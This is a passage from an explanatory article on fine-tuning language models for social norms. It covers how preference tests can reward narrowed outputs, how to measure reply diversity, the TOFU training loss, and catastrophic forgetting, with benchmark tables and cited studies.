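An invented example shows why a preference test can reward this narrowing. For the same small mistake, 60% of people prefer a long apology and 40% a brief one. The untuned model writes long and brief apologies in exactly those proportions, while the fine-tuned model always writes a long one.

In 60% of comparisons, both apologies are long, and each model wins half. In the other 40%, the judge sees a long and a brief apology, and 60% of judges choose the long one. The fine-tuned model's preference rate is

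0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.54

| | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rate | 46% | 54% |
| Chance of giving a person the apology they prefer | 52% | 60% |
| Chance that two of its apologies differ in kind | 48% | 0% |

The fine-tuned model scores better on the first two measures, although the untuned model represents people perfectly. Majority voting makes the distortion worse. With a very large panel, the long apology wins every comparison in which the two models' responses differ, and the fine-tuned model's preference rate rises to 70%. People who like brief apologies get one 40% of the time from the untuned model and never from the fine-tuned one.

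To detect this, evaluators need several continuations of each opening from each model, at the temperature that users will get. Counting different words isn't enough, because two continuations can share few words and still both contain three promises to be more careful. Native speakers should instead sort the replies by what they do, such as accepting, deflecting or rejecting a compliment. They should also collect replies to the same openings from a broad group of people, and compare the shares:

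distance = ½ · Σ |model's share of type k − people's share of type k|

In the apology example, the distance is 0 for the untuned model and 0.4 for the fine-tuned one. A model that produced many strange replies would also have a large distance, so a model can't do well on this measure through variety alone.

Evaluators should repeat the comparison for different relationships, because a model may vary its replies at random without adapting them to the listener. They can also ask judges what they would have said and report preference rates separately for judges grouped by their answers. In the example, the fine-tuned model wins 70% of the time among judges who like long apologies and 30% among the rest.

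Narrowing also occurs with non-cultural data. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine models on general instructions or mathematics problems and found that their outputs became less varied. They propose that this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in a small training set and forgets some of what it learned earlier. In NormGenesis, a few short apologies among many long ones would be a rare pattern.

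Their remedy, called TOFU, replaces the usual training loss for each token, −log p, with

−g(p) · β · log p_β

The weight g(p) is small for tokens the model already predicts with high probability, so rarer patterns have more influence on training. The probability p_β comes from a sharpened copy of the model's predictions, with β between 0 and 1. Because the copy's probabilities are more concentrated, it can fit the examples while the model's own predictions stay spread out. Klypa and Cherednichenko report more varied outputs of similar quality, though they did not test social norms.

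### Forgetting and cultural markers

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *The Culture Funnel* compares two ways of adding cultural content that could differ in how much forgetting they cause. It starts from the observation that cultural material becomes scarce in the later stages of training. An automatic tagger found such material in 65% of documents sampled from a pretraining collection, 12% of an instruction dataset, and under 1% of a dataset for training reasoning.

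One approach was to further train Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the 474,800 cultural examples from an instruction set. That is nearly 400 times the number of dialogues in a NormGenesis training set. The other approach started from the base version of the model and used all 3.1 million examples, with markers for the subject, the task, the kind of cultural content and the place. The researchers put these markers between the prompt and the answer. They left them out for half the prompts and dropped others at random, so that the model couldn't rely on always having them.

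| Benchmark | What it tests | Finished model → after cultural examples | Full data without markers → with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Social norms | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| BLEnD | Everyday cultural knowledge | 32.8 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 67.0 → 67.0 | 41.3 → 47.3 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 60.1 → 55.1 | 55.1 → 55.1 |
| Global-MMLU | General knowledge | 53.5 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 47.2 |

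The markers' eight-point gain on NormAd comes from only one of four ways of running the test, with prompts in many languages and no step-by-step reasoning. With English prompts and no reasoning, the markers added 2.8 points. When the models reasoned first, the markers lowered the score by 3.7 points in English and 3.9 in the multilingual version. On average, the markers added 0.8 points across the four. Training on the cultural examples alone improved the finished model in all four, by 1.3 points on average. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two approaches started from different models, so neither is clearly better for social norms.

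The finished model scored five points lower in mathematics after training on the cultural examples, but their content may not be the cause. The model trained on the full instruction set, most of which is not cultural, also scored 55.1 on MGSM. Perhaps any further training on this data would have lowered the finished model's score to about that level. Training it on the same number of non-cultural examples would test this.

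A model can also score lower after fine-tuning without having lost the knowledge being tested. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. After training on NormAd alone, the F1 of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 45.4% to 19.6%, and Gemma-2-9B scored 8.1%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so Gemma must have failed to give usable answers to most questions. They also suspect a loss of instruction-following. When they trained the models on NormAd and survey answers together, Llama scored 50.4% and Gemma 55.2%, so the knowledge was evidently still there.

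*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly concludes that models fine-tuned to reason in Greek still had almost all the knowledge they seemed to have forgotten. An answer in the wrong form still fails the user, but it is much easier to fix than lost knowledge. Evaluators can tell the two apart by counting unusable answers and checking the probability the model gives each option.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into the new training data greatly reduces real forgetting. Few outsiders have the pretraining data, but the model can generate a substitute. For example, researchers fine-tuning on 1,200 norm dialogues could first have the model answer a few thousand ordinary requests, then train it on both sets together. A low learning rate also helps but takes many more training steps. Neither method removes forgetting completely, because a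 model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on how much it loses.
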